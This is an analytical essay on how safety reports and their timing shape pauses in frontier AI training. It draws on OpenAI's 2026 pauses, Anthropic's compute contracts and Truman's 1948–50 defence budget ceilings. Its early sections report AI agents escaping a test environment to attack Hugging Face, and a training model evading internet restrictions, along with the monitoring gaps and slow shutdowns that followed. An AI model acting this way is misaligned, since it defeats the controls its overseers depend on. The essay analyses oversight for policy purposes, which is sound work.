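The first pause followed the July incident in which AI agents under test broke out of a controlled environment. They attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume.

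On 7 August OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the slowdown public that day.

OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, but continued smaller-scale training and tests. The July incident was probably the main cause of this halt. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as the announcement's wording suggests, they began by 4 August, before the formal finding on Astra, although staff may already have had early signs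 of its abilities.

Other work stayed paused for longer. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold pending more evidence of alignment, and gave no start date. Many jobs involving Astra waited until engineers moved them to better protected systems, starting with safety research. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so the incident also affected how the company used its computing budget.

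OpenAI announced the halt as its own decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also applied. It requires safeguards during development as well as at release for a model at the Critical level. A test result triggers this requirement, whatever the date. OpenAI was also free to change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

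### The September halt

On 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

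OpenAI extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and attack the system themselves to look for other gaps. They gave much of that work to AI agents, which found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engineers fixed the flaws and tightened network security. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

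OpenAI abandoned the model that had reached the chatbot, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The other runs were delayed, but OpenAI lost the computing it had already used on this one.

| | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The July incident, then the Astra finding on 7 August | 20 September |
| First halt | Immediately after the incident | About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |
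| First public notice | 21 July for the incident, 7 August for the slowdown | Late September, during the pause |
| Restart | Part of the work by 18 August | 1 October |
| Official account | 18 August for the pause, 26 August for the incident | Late September for the incident, 23 October for the restart |

Both times, OpenAI stopped work first and published its account later. The public learned of the October restart three weeks later, from a post covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that post, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

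### Scheduled reports and legal deadlines

No public evidence links either pause to a scheduled report. One began on 20 September, the day of a documented breach, and OpenAI tied the restart on 1 October to its security tests. If OpenAI sends California its quarterly risk summary at the end of each calendar quarter, one was due the day before the restart, but the timing may be a coincidence. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, if it applied, would have expired on 5 October, after training had resumed.

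OpenAI also made the Astra finding under a policy that goes beyond its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers those duties, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which can be stricter than the law. After the July incident, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company didn't think the law already required this monitoring.

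Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Axios, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Anthropic did not pause in the month of its scheduled report, while OpenAI paused in response to an incident and a test result. This comparison does not support the idea that scheduled reports cause pauses, although two companies with different models and different incidents can't establish a general rule.

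The July incident provides one argument for regular reviews. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's concession in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A fortnightly review might have brought those signals to someone with the authority to act.

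But the review could easily have missed the problem if it relied on a report compiled from OpenAI's monitoring alerts. The monitoring at the time concentrated on frontier training runs and internal use, and didn't cover all the other work in which models used tools. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Only continuous monitoring could have reliably detected the escape before the breach.

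### Reports due before the next step

OpenAI's main response was to require documents and reviews before work could proceed. The training run that went wrong in September already had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That safety case relied on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect that the model had reached the internet, but this disproved the first assumption, so the argument for continuing no longer held.

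The safety case may have helped staff see why they should stop other runs as well as the affected one, because those runs relied on the same network restrictions. It is harder to show that staff would have kept going without the safety case, because OpenAI had also stopped work immediately after the July incident, before it introduced safety cases.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the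 run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it.

These guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, also describes reviews for later stages. A model needs one safety review before it moves from closed research systems to practical work by staff, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

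A report due at a decision point always arrives while the decision is still open, because the project can't proceed without it. By contrast, a quarterly summary due on September 30 would have described the failed network restriction ten days after it mattered. A safety case also has a built-in consequence, since a missing or rejected one blocks the run. A company that files late under a calendar rule may face a fine, but its training continues.

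OpenAI has built part of this rule into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A central system, Control Room, checks that a job still has permission each time it requests output from a model, and can cut the job off within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This fast cutoff would have saved little time in September, because staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to give that instruction.

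Decision-point reports also have weaknesses. The people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and at OpenAI the executives who hold the vetoes also have products to release. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company also decides what counts as a new stage. If staff gradually give an internal model more access, there may be no obvious moment when a report is due. Calendar reports are better at catching gradual changes because someone has to check again even when nobody has asked for permission to do anything new.

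### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI made its September decision without knowing whether other companies would have done the same. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and propose common standards. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

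A shared limit would change the calculation in the timing rule. Much of the disadvantage of pausing alone is falling behind rivals, and that disadvantage shrinks if the rivals must stop at the same point. A report might then justify a pause by all the companies even if it couldn't justify a pause by one alone.

Altman and Brockman's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a lower score means the model predicted the text better.

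OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores on 22 November. OpenAI measures them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the model at 0.76 47%. A score of 0.70, where the range of expected new abilities begins, corresponds to about 50%.

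The differences in score are small for such large changes in ability, so a limit would require precise measurement. An error of 0.02 is a third of the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a date. It also reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

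As Hindustan Times points out, perplexity may also fail to reflect large gains that a model makes after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its pretraining score. A company that reached the limit could move its computing power into reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had to halt in both August and September.

A useful report against such a limit would therefore need to cover the finished model's abilities as well as its pretraining score. An outside tester would have to score every company's models on the same hidden text and measure error per character instead of per token. The report would also need to cover how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman want this to be the main condition for passing the first threshold, but companies haven't yet agreed on how to measure it.

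Companies usually have an incentive to make their models look strong on AI tests, but a limit would reward them for making the models look weak. A company could exclude the kind of code the test contains from pretraining, or submit an early version of the model for scoring. Outsiders would need access to training records to notice either. Leaked test text would make a model look closer to the limit than it is.

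One advantage of perplexity for timing reports is that developers can measure it throughout pretraining and forecast a run's final score, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities require a model that can already do useful work. A report could then be due when the forecast comes within a set distance of the limit, early enough that stopping the run would still save much of the computing. Quarterly reports would be riskier, because OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before and a run could cross the limit between two filings.

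The proposal doesn't specify who would check the reports or decide when a limit should rise. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's version leaves open who would verify that a company had met the safety milestone.

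## AI computing budgets fixed by long contracts

A shared limit like the one OpenAI proposes would apply to companies that have already promised to pay for years of computing power. Anthropic's promises are unusually well documented because it had to describe them to investors before going public. In an amended filing of 2 November 2026, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the previous quarter and made an operating loss.

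### What Anthropic has signed

Of the $895 billion Anthropic committed to spend on data centres, about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion, half the total, is due by the end of 2030, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

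About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total on 2 November is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. Roughly $680 billion, or 76%, is not. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from an earlier draft, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which had a smaller total of $518 billion. The $895.4 billion also excludes deals without a fixed dollar commitment. For these, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's.

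The exit terms vary a good deal between suppliers. Those in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with the Google amount updated from the November filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
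| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | As with Google, after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets |
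| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time; otherwise as with Nscale |

Using fewer machines doesn't reduce the largest cloud bills. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, and its Amazon contract has similar terms.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are the big exception. They would end in late April and late June 2027 if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February, so it should arrive while this decision, which affects about $3.1 billion a month, is still open. The timing is coincidental, but it gives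 the report an unusually good chance to inform a decision about total capacity.

Anthropic might also try to pass unwanted machines on to someone else, but that would be harder with Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, than with Nvidia's, because fewer companies can use them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA made this point about leased TPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). In one $63 billion financing deal, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little. This guarantee doesn't give Anthropic a cheap way to get out of its commitment.

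Capacity can also shrink without any decision by Anthropic. Some suppliers depend on outside finance for their chips and buildings, and Anthropic warned that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that finance became unavailable, as Shetti and Basil reported in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. Lenders' refusal to finance suppliers could therefore reduce Anthropic's computing power in 2028 more easily than a risk report could.

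### The suppliers' own commitments

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion. This includes $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

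The $3 trillion covers more than AI. Meta's share includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The count also leaves out existing leases and debt, and the companies report their commitments in different ways, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft presumably buy some of their chips and buildings to serve Anthropic, so adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the $3 trillion would count some capacity twice.

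Just under half of Meta's total is for data centre leases that haven't started, with payments spread over up to 30 years. A cloud company that has signed leases like these has little reason to let its own customers end their contracts early.

### What the contracts leave open

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so by December 2026 it has probably settled most of what it will have in 2027. It can still add capacity at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, when customers wanted more than it could supply, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost considerably more than capacity under its long contracts. Reducing the total is much harder, except where a contract allows an early exit.

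The contracts leave Anthropic to decide how to use the machines, and it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware calculated from the accounts that the share of spending on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The share for training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66%, while the total bill nearly quadrupled.

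That shift took a year, but a company can move work around a shared computing pool faster. OpenAI similarly assigned computing to extra monitoring within weeks of its July incident. Anthropic may be a little slower because its engineers have to adapt software to each type of chip it uses.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to split computing among training, research and serving. Its main cost categories don't separate out safety research, so its published accounts would look the same if it doubled or halved the computing for safety. Its stated worry about allocation is commercial. If it fails to direct computing effectively, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

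A risk report is therefore more likely to change how a company divides its computing than the total amount, but outsiders are much less able to see that kind of change. Anthropic's Risk Reports should help executives judge how much safety work they need. To tell whether a report changed the allocation, a reader would need to know how much computing safety work received before and after it.

Anthropic's total minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June and about $314 billion at the end of September. The February Risk Report gave no reason to buy less. The August report rated the risk higher, yet Anthropic and SpaceX were still amending their agreements in October. The maximum value of those agreements rose from $84.5 billion in the draft Reuters saw in September to $120.5 billion in the public filing.

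Companies negotiate such deals for months, and Anthropic needs much of the capacity for customers, so the growth doesn't show that executives ignored the August report. But the growth does make it unlikely that the higher rating led them to cut the total. These figures don't show whether either report changed the share of computing used for safety.

### A quarterly report and a five-year contract

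Suppose a company signs a contract on 1 January 2027 for machines that become available on 1 April 2028, 15 months later. It will pay $1 billion a quarter for five years, or $20 billion in all, whether or not it uses them. It plans to devote 60% of the capacity to training, 30% to serving customers and 10% to safety research. It also writes a risk report at the end of every quarter.

Five reports are due before the machines are available and 20 more before the contract ends in March 2033. The company must pay the $20 billion whatever these reports show. But if the ninth report, at the end of March 2029, shows that safety research is falling behind, the company can move a tenth of its capacity from training to safety as soon as engineers can rearrange the work. This would double safety's share and redirect $1.6 billion of computing over the remaining 16 quarters. The bill would stay the same,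 but the company would do less training.

To influence the total computing budget, a report would have to arrive before the contract was signed, when nobody could yet test the models that would run on the machines. At METR's January pace, AI time horizons would grow about 11-fold in the 15 months before the machines became available. The report would therefore need to include forecasts of capabilities and the safety work they would require. The 2024 US rule similarly covered planned training runs. Even an accurate report on current models would be of little help in deciding how much capacity to buy.

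### Why fixed payments can make a pause more expensive

A computing contract sets a minimum on a company's spending as well as a maximum, whereas President Truman's 1948 military budget ceiling set only a maximum. The company has to pay for the machines whether or not it uses them, so it has a reason to keep them busy, and this makes a pause in training more expensive.

To apply the timing rule, let V be the value the company expects from a quarter of training and R the rent for the machines over that quarter. If the company rents by the quarter and pauses for one, it loses V but saves R, so the pause costs V − R. Under the fixed contract, it owes the rent either way, so the pause costs V.

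In the example, R for the training machines is $600 million. If V is $800 million, a pause costs $200 million with flexible rent and $800 million with the fixed contract. If a report showed that a pause would avoid a $500 million loss, pausing would be worthwhile with flexible rent but not with the fixed contract.

This argument is weaker if the company can use the machines for other work during the pause, such as serving customers or safety research. If that work is worth U, the pause costs only V − U. If U is $400 million, the cost falls to $400 million, and the same report again justifies a pause.

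Anthropic was in roughly this position in late 2026. Customers wanted more computing than it had, and machines freed by a pause in training could have replaced some of the expensive short-term capacity. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) warns that Anthropic could be left paying for idle computers if demand falls short. In that case, U would be close to zero, and a pause would cost nearly the full V.

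A long pause would also put pressure on Anthropic's finances. Its infrastructure costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on use, so slow growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. At the third quarter's rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027. That revenue also depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for a year, it might lose much of its revenue and still have to pay its commitments.

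Anthropic can afford a pause of a few weeks much more easily than a long slowdown. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock market listing in November raised about $81.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). It delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks despite the contracts. The contracts matter more for the long, industry-wide slowdown that Amodei has called for. Mowshowitz, in the thezvi post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. Even if its competitors agreed to slow down, each company would still have to pay its own computing bills.

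Better contracts could reduce the problem. Anthropic's existing agreements already let it leave in some cases of late delivery or serious breach. A similar clause could let a developer postpone payments when a safety report leads it to halt training, so that halting would save it some money. Suppliers with large debts would charge more for such a clause and would probably want someone other than the developer to confirm that the halt was necessary.

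## The US military budget ceilings of 1948 to 1950

President Harry Truman put ceilings on the US military budget after the Second World War and, unlike a company bound by long contracts, he could change them at any time. His officials gave him many reasons to raise them. Some sent cost estimates for the forces they thought necessary, and others wrote statements of national policy for the National Security Council, which Congress had created in 1947 to advise the president. The estimates followed the annual budget calendar, but the policy statements had no regular due date. Congress did not require defence reviews at fixed intervals by law until much later. The government has since published many private memos from these years, so readers can follow the president's reasons, which is rarely possible for an AI company.

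According to *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, the official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Truman asked Congress in January 1948 for $9.8 billion for the military in fiscal 1949. After a war scare in March he added to the request, and by May it had grown by a third, to about $13.1 billion. He didn't want the growth to continue. On 13 May he told Secretary of Defense James Forrestal and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the probable limit for fiscal 1950 was $15 billion, more than 13 months before that fiscal year would begin in July 1949. The limit applied to new authority to commit money, some of which would be spent in later years.

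### A policy to guide the budget

Forrestal wanted to work in the opposite order. The National Security Council would state the country's aims, the Joint Chiefs would plan the forces those aims required, and the services would price the plan before anyone cut it to fit the president's limit. The council repeatedly failed at the first step. Its staff had begun work on a policy statement in December 1947, but the draft of March 1948 recommended a build-up without specifying its size, and the council sent it back for revision. In June Admiral William Leahy, who presided over the Joint Chiefs, complained that they were "working in the dark".

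Later that month the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. On 10 July Forrestal asked the council to study, as its highest priority, how much military strength the world situation required. He told Truman that the military's estimates and the size of the national budget should both depend on the answer. The National Security Council's *NSC 20/1* (1948), an early response to the request, records his argument that "no logical decisions" could be made about the military's share of the country's resources without a full statement of policy.

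Truman answered within days, agreeing to the study but refusing to let it guide the budget. He wrote that Forrestal's responsibility was to bring the services together and agree a programme within the limits already allowed. On 15 July he confirmed the $15 billion figure for planning. His budget director, James Webb, reserved $525 million of it for stockpiles of critical materials, which left a little over $14.4 billion for the armed forces. Webb also promised to consider adjusting the figure if changes in the international situation seemed to justify it, but he did not tie any adjustment to the study's findings.

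### From $29 billion to $14.4 billion

On 17 July Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs to estimate the forces they needed on military grounds alone. They couldn't agree, so they passed on what each service had asked for. On 16 August those requests came to almost $29 billion, twice the limit. A committee of three senior officers then questioned the services for seven weeks and, on 1 October, recommended $23.6 billion. It also calculated that keeping the existing forces at their current readiness would cost $18.6 billion, because of inflation and the cost of new aircraft. This was probably the most useful number in the exercise, because it meant a level budget would buy a weaker military.

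The committee had worked from a plan for war with the Soviet Union, which the chiefs had approved in May without regard to cost. When they tried to cut the total, General Omar Bradley of the Army proposed giving up all operations in the eastern Mediterranean, which would have saved about $6.5 billion. The Navy, whose aircraft carriers would have fought there, objected strongly. Its chief, Admiral Louis Denfeld, then told Forrestal that the Navy doubted the Air Force's bombers could reach their targets. Forrestal complained that the work had become a "competition for dollars".

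On 5 October Forrestal warned Truman that, under the limit, the United States could do little in a war except bomb the Soviet Union from bases in England. Truman let him prepare a larger budget but wanted it kept in reserve in case the international situation got worse. Forrestal looked for support, above all from Secretary of State George Marshall. Marshall wrote from Paris on 8 November that he thought Americans would refuse to pay for a military designed to be ready for war. In mid-November the chiefs agreed on an intermediate budget of $16.9 billion, which Forrestal approved on the 17th.

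The National Security Council adopted its policy statement, NSC 20/4, six days later, 136 days after Forrestal had asked for it. Eight days after that, on 1 December, Forrestal submitted the budget to Truman with three options and recommended the middle one.

| | $14.4 billion | $16.9 billion | $23 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 677,000 people, 10 divisions | 800,000 people, 12 divisions | 800,000 people, 12 divisions |
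| Navy and Marines | 527,000 people, 287 combat ships | 580,000 people, 319 combat ships | 662,000 people, 382 combat ships |
| Air Force | 412,000 people, 48 groups | 460,000 people, 59 groups | 489,000 people, 70 groups |

(An air group was a unit of several squadrons.)

The next day Truman wrote to Webb, "The $14.4 billion budget is the one we will adopt." On 9 December Forrestal and the chiefs presented their case to him with charts, in a meeting that lasted less than an hour. Forrestal saw him again on 20 December, but Truman did not change his decision.

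The months of estimating did affect how the services divided the money. The Air Force had asked for the smallest of the three shares in August, about 31%, but had the largest in the December budget, about 35%. Forrestal also settled a dispute over heavy aircraft carriers by allowing the Navy eight, three fewer than it was operating. The ceiling itself encouraged the shift toward the Air Force, because bombers seemed to offer security for less money than large fleets and armies. But Forrestal and the chiefs still had to decide what to give up, and the estimates gave them a basis for doing so.

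Congress tried to change the division further. The House voted 271 to 1 for a budget that would enlarge the Air Force from 48 groups to 58. The final law gave the Air Force about $650 million more than Truman had requested, and the Army and Navy less. Truman signed it on 29 October 1949, four months into the fiscal year, and announced that he would impound the extra money, so the Air Force could not use it. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1949), he described his own programme as a balance between security needs and economic problems at home.

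### Whether the policy statement came too late

The policy's lateness could explain Forrestal's failure. He had asked for a policy to guide the estimates, but the council delivered it after the last estimate was finished. The Office of the Secretary of Defense names this delay as one of two main obstacles to his reform of the budget process. The other was the extra request for fiscal 1949, which took up so much of the spring that his staff had about half the usual time for early work on fiscal 1950.

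The delay hurt the budget process but does little to explain the size of the budget. The National Security Council's *NSC 20/4* (1948) contained no force levels or costs and did not call for a larger budget. It said that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months, but that the Soviet government was probably not planning a deliberate war with the United States. It recommended a level of readiness that the country could maintain as long as necessary, and listed "inadequate or excessive" spending on arms and foreign aid among the things that could weaken the United States. If Forrestal had received this document in July, Truman could have quoted it to defend the ceiling.

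Truman's side had already seen the main argument by then. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, had made it in a paper on 23 June, 22 days before Truman confirmed the limit. Kennan thought war was possible but not probable, and he preferred steady, indefinite preparedness to a rapid build-up timed for a year of special danger. His staff later wrote the draft on which NSC 20/4 was based. An earlier deadline would probably have produced the same advice sooner.

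Forrestal had approved the $16.9 billion figure before the council adopted NSC 20/4, so the figure came from the chiefs' negotiations. Drew (1994), in *NSC-68*, a collection of documents from the period, says that Forrestal based his December appeal partly on NSC 20/4's call for readiness, and he may well have used it to strengthen his case. The chiefs gave Truman little help in judging the figure. In November they sent the council a long list of American commitments and warned that the forces were insufficient, but they didn't show step by step what would go wrong at $14.4 billion that $16.9 billion would prevent.

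The decision was also still open when these papers arrived, so the freeze date under the timing rule had not passed. Truman had raised the previous year's budget by a third within months, and he had allowed for a reserve budget in October. If he had changed his mind in early December, he could have sent Congress the larger request in January with little extra administrative work. After that he could still have asked for a supplement, although the aircraft it paid for would have arrived later. He did not change his mind because he did not accept that the loss from weaker forces was greater than the cost of stronger ones.

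Truman set the ceiling mainly because he was worried about inflation and wanted a budget surplus to reduce the national debt. Even with the $14.4 billion limit, the budget he presented in January 1949 showed a deficit of $873 million. If the services had spent all of Forrestal's extra $2.5 billion in the same year, the deficit would have risen to about $3.4 billion. Cash spending on defence was already rising because of earlier decisions. In his budget message, Truman expected it to grow from $11.8 billion in fiscal 1949 to $14.3 billion in fiscal 1950, and again in 1951, as manufacturers delivered aircraft and ships already on order.

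The timing of Truman's budget decisions fits a lasting belief in limited spending better than it fits election politics. He rejected Forrestal's budget a month after winning the election and lowered the ceiling further the following summer. Time's *Background For War*, an article on why the United States was unarmed when the Korean War began, blamed an "election-minded" Truman and a Congress that put politics first. The election probably did make a larger budget less welcome, and Drew notes that during the campaign Truman called for reducing defence spending to between $5 billion and $7 billion.

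The services' quarrels also weakened Forrestal. The Navy doubted the Air Force's bombers, and the Army and Air Force doubted the Navy's carriers, which gave Truman some reason to think the military could manage with less. But the quarrels can't explain the ceiling, because Truman had set it before the estimates began. By December the chiefs had agreed on all three budgets, but this didn't change his answer.

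An earlier policy could have helped at one point. If the National Security Council had decided by June whether the United States would fight for the eastern Mediterranean, the planners could have included or left out $6.5 billion of forces before pricing anything. The chiefs would have had less to argue about in October, and Forrestal could have spent the autumn explaining the risks of the smaller budget instead of trying to get figures. But that would have required a more specific document than NSC 20/4, which the council's staff had still not produced the following year. In their 1949 draft, *Measures Required To Achieve U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR*, the staff again asked for readiness that the country could maintain and for care not to damage the economy.

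An earlier due date would not have given the policy authority over the budget, because Truman had ruled that out in July. He did not have to respond to the estimates, explain why he rejected them, or change the ceiling if they exceeded it by a set amount. Forrestal could only try to persuade Truman, who had already made up his mind.

### The lower ceiling for fiscal 1951

The next budget began with a similar misunderstanding. In early 1949 General Dwight Eisenhower, who was advising the Joint Chiefs part-time, assumed that the limit would again be about $15 billion. His first draft of the budget came to $15.4 billion for the services alone. Meanwhile Truman's budget staff had started to worry about a recession. They predicted federal deficits of $4 billion to $8 billion a year for four years, and military programmes were the largest part of the budget they could cut.

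On 1 July 1949 Truman met his senior advisers and set the military ceiling at $13 billion. At the same meeting he handed over letters asking the National Security Council and his economic advisers to consider which security and international programmes the country should undertake in fiscal 1951, so the study of the ceiling's consequences began the day he set it. The Defense Department sent its detailed estimates to the budget office on 15 September, and the council received the draft study two weeks later.

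The study found that the military could maintain "substantially the same degree" of strength under the $13 billion ceiling, given planned savings, but that further cuts would carry grave risks. The first finding may have been honest, but the question encouraged that answer. Officials took the ceiling as given and looked for a way to work within it. The Joint Chiefs warned that lower spending would make it harder to carry out existing policy, but they didn't ask for an immediate change of policy.

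The draft was also out of date when the council received it. Six days earlier, on 23 September, Truman had announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The draft was finished before the news became public and didn't address what the test meant for American security. The news didn't change the budget either. At first the chiefs recommended only a careful review of civil defence, and in January 1950 Truman asked Congress for just under $13.1 billion. The armed forces continued to shrink, from 1,668,000 people in January 1949 to 1,460,000 in June 1950.

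The State Department had offered to write annual reports on the world outlook that could keep NSC 20/4 up to date. Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal in March 1949, accepted on condition that the reports didn't replace proper integration of foreign, domestic and military policy. Truman reopened the question through a separate review, not a yearly update. He ordered the review of the country's aims in peace and war on 31 January 1950, when he decided to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb, in response to the concerns of some of his advisers. The review replaced a policy report that the council had asked its staff earlier that month to prepare.

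### NSC 68 and the missing price

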